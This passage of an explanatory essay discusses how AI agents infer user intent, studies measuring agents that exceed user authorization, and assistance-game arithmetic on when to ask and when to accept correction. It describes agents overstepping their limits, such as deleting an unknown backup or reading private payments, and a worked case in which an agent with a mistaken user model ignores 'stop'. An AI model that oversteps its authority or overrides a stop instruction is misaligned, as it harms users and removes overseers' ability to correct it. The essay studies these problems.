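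This result shows how easily a test can fail to measure what it is supposed to. An agent that receives a list of permitted actions doesn't have to infer its limits, just as GT-CATS didn't have to infer a pilot's goal when it received the same clearance as the pilot. The test also suggests that stating the limits is a practical remedy. But users can only state the limits they think of, and an agent might delete an old backup that the user didn't know existed.

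Researchers also have to decide when an agent has done too much. *OverAct* (2026) studies agents that can access private data and uses a strict standard, under which an agent may do only what the user's literal words require. If a user asks a banking agent to "check my balance", reading recent payments would exceed the request. The paper distinguishes this standard from what the user would want, and acknowledges that going beyond the literal request isn't always unwelcome or harmful.

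A strict standard makes results easier to reproduce, but it doesn't measure how well an agent has inferred the user's wishes. One person may be grateful for a warning about a suspicious payment, while another may consider it snooping. Researchers would have to ask the account holders to find out how each of them felt.

Outside observers can disagree about where permission ends. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests whether agents exceed the authority users give them. Its automated judge agreed with a human on 97% of the overreach decisions that the researchers checked. In one disagreement, the judge treated background information as permission, while the human read the request more narrowly. The paper recommends using several human judges in future, which would help define reasonable limits but wouldn't reveal what a particular user meant.

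### Why an uncertain machine has reason to ask

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine both try to get the person what they want. Only the person knows what that is. The machine assigns a probability to each possibility and revises these probabilities as the person speaks and acts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley introduced the formal version in 2016.

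Suppose the machine can take an action whose value to the person is *V*, and doing nothing has a value of zero. If it acts, the expected value is the average of *V* over all the possibilities. If it lets the person decide, they will allow the action only when *V* is positive, so the expected value is the average of max(*V*, 0). This is never lower than the expected value of acting or of doing nothing. The machine therefore has a reason to ask, provided the burden of asking doesn't outweigh the benefit of the answer.

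For example, an agent cleaning up a folder finds an old backup. Deleting it is worth 1 if the user wants it gone and −10 if they don't:

| Probability that the user wants it deleted | Delete it | Leave it | Ask, before counting the cost of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent is 90% confident in the goal it has inferred, it should ask unless asking lowers the payoff by more than 0.9. At 99% confidence, it should ask only if asking lowers the payoff by less than 0.1. If it is certain, it has nothing to gain from asking.

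The same reasoning gives the agent grounds to accept correction. Suppose it is 99% sure that the user wants the backup deleted, and is about to delete it when the user types "stop". The agent assumes that people who want a deletion type this 1% of the time, while people who don't want it type this 90% of the time. The probability that this user wants the backup deleted then falls to about 52%, and the expected value of continuing is about −4.2, so the agent should stop.

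But this conclusion depends on the agent's model of the user. If it assumes that nervous users say "stop" half the time even when they want the deletion, the probability that the user wants it falls only to about 98%. Deleting the backup still has an expected value of about 0.8, so the agent would ignore the instruction. If it started out certain that the user wanted the deletion, no instruction could change its estimate.

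Ryan Carey has made this objection to the formal theory, arguing that a machine with a mistaken model of human preferences may not accept shutdown. Rouse and Hammer's incomplete models raise the same problem, because the user's real goal may not be among those the machine considers.

The person can also be mistaken or unable to answer. An unconscious F-16 pilot, for example, cannot say whether to pull up. The argument for letting the person decide is strongest when they understand the action and have time to judge it.

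A designer can make "stop" halt the agent regardless of what it has inferred, so that the most important correction doesn't depend on the model. Airbus similarly introduced a modification after the earlier A300 incidents that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard enough against it. An unconditional stop protects users from a wrong inference about what "stop" means, but it can't undo what the agent has already done.

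Language-model agents don't necessarily reason this way. Training can teach a model to ask questions without giving it reliable probabilities for what its user wants. Pu and colleagues conclude that current agents lack robust ways to recognise missing information and to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption.

### Which cockpit lessons have researchers tested?

Funk and Miller argued that an aid should show its user what it has inferred. This is easy for a language-model agent, which can write "I'll delete the temporary files and leave the backups" before it starts. But none of these experiments compared the same agent with and without such a statement. The case for these statements still rests on an analogy with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. Pilots liked its intent display, but researchers never tested the display separately. A written statement can also omit an action the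 user would have objected to.

Researchers have partly tested whether users can correct an agent with little effort. A correction may take only a sentence, but the agent has to use it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder often searched the code again for files whose locations the simulated user had just given. It solved 52% of the problems when it was given file locations and 55% when it wasn't. The two groups contained different problems, so the information may not have hurt its performance, but it didn't help much. The experiment didn't measure how much effort real people spend on corrections, or how they recover when the agent has already sent an email or deleted a file.

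Pu and colleagues tested the effect of concern about interrupting the user more directly. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting and waiting to answer or that the user was a busy executive. With the busy executive, the number of questions over 300 attempts fell from 266 to 124, and the benefit from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points on a measure of partial progress. The researchers didn't assign a value to the executive's time, so the experiment can't show whether asking fewer than half as many questions was worth losing about a third of the benefit.

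An assistant also has to consider how much harm a wrong action would do. Deleting a file by mistake may be far worse than asking an unnecessary question, even if the assistant is equally unsure what the user wants in both cases. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sorts actions by whether they spend money, send or publish something, delete something, or read private information. Its participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the stated goals.

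Sorting actions this way is simpler than calculating a threshold for each one, but it can block useful work. In the scripted day, every attempt to read private information was overreach, so a user could have blocked them all without losing anything. A real assistant, however, may need to read a bank statement to do what its user asked.

Measurement of false positives has improved most since the cockpit programmes. The CATS reports include no false-alarm rate, while Vijayvargiya and colleagues published how often agents asked unnecessary questions and how often they failed to ask necessary ones. These rates don't measure how often an agent infers the right goal. In both clarification experiments, language models with the complete instructions played the users, whereas real users may not know exactly what they want until they see what the agent has done.
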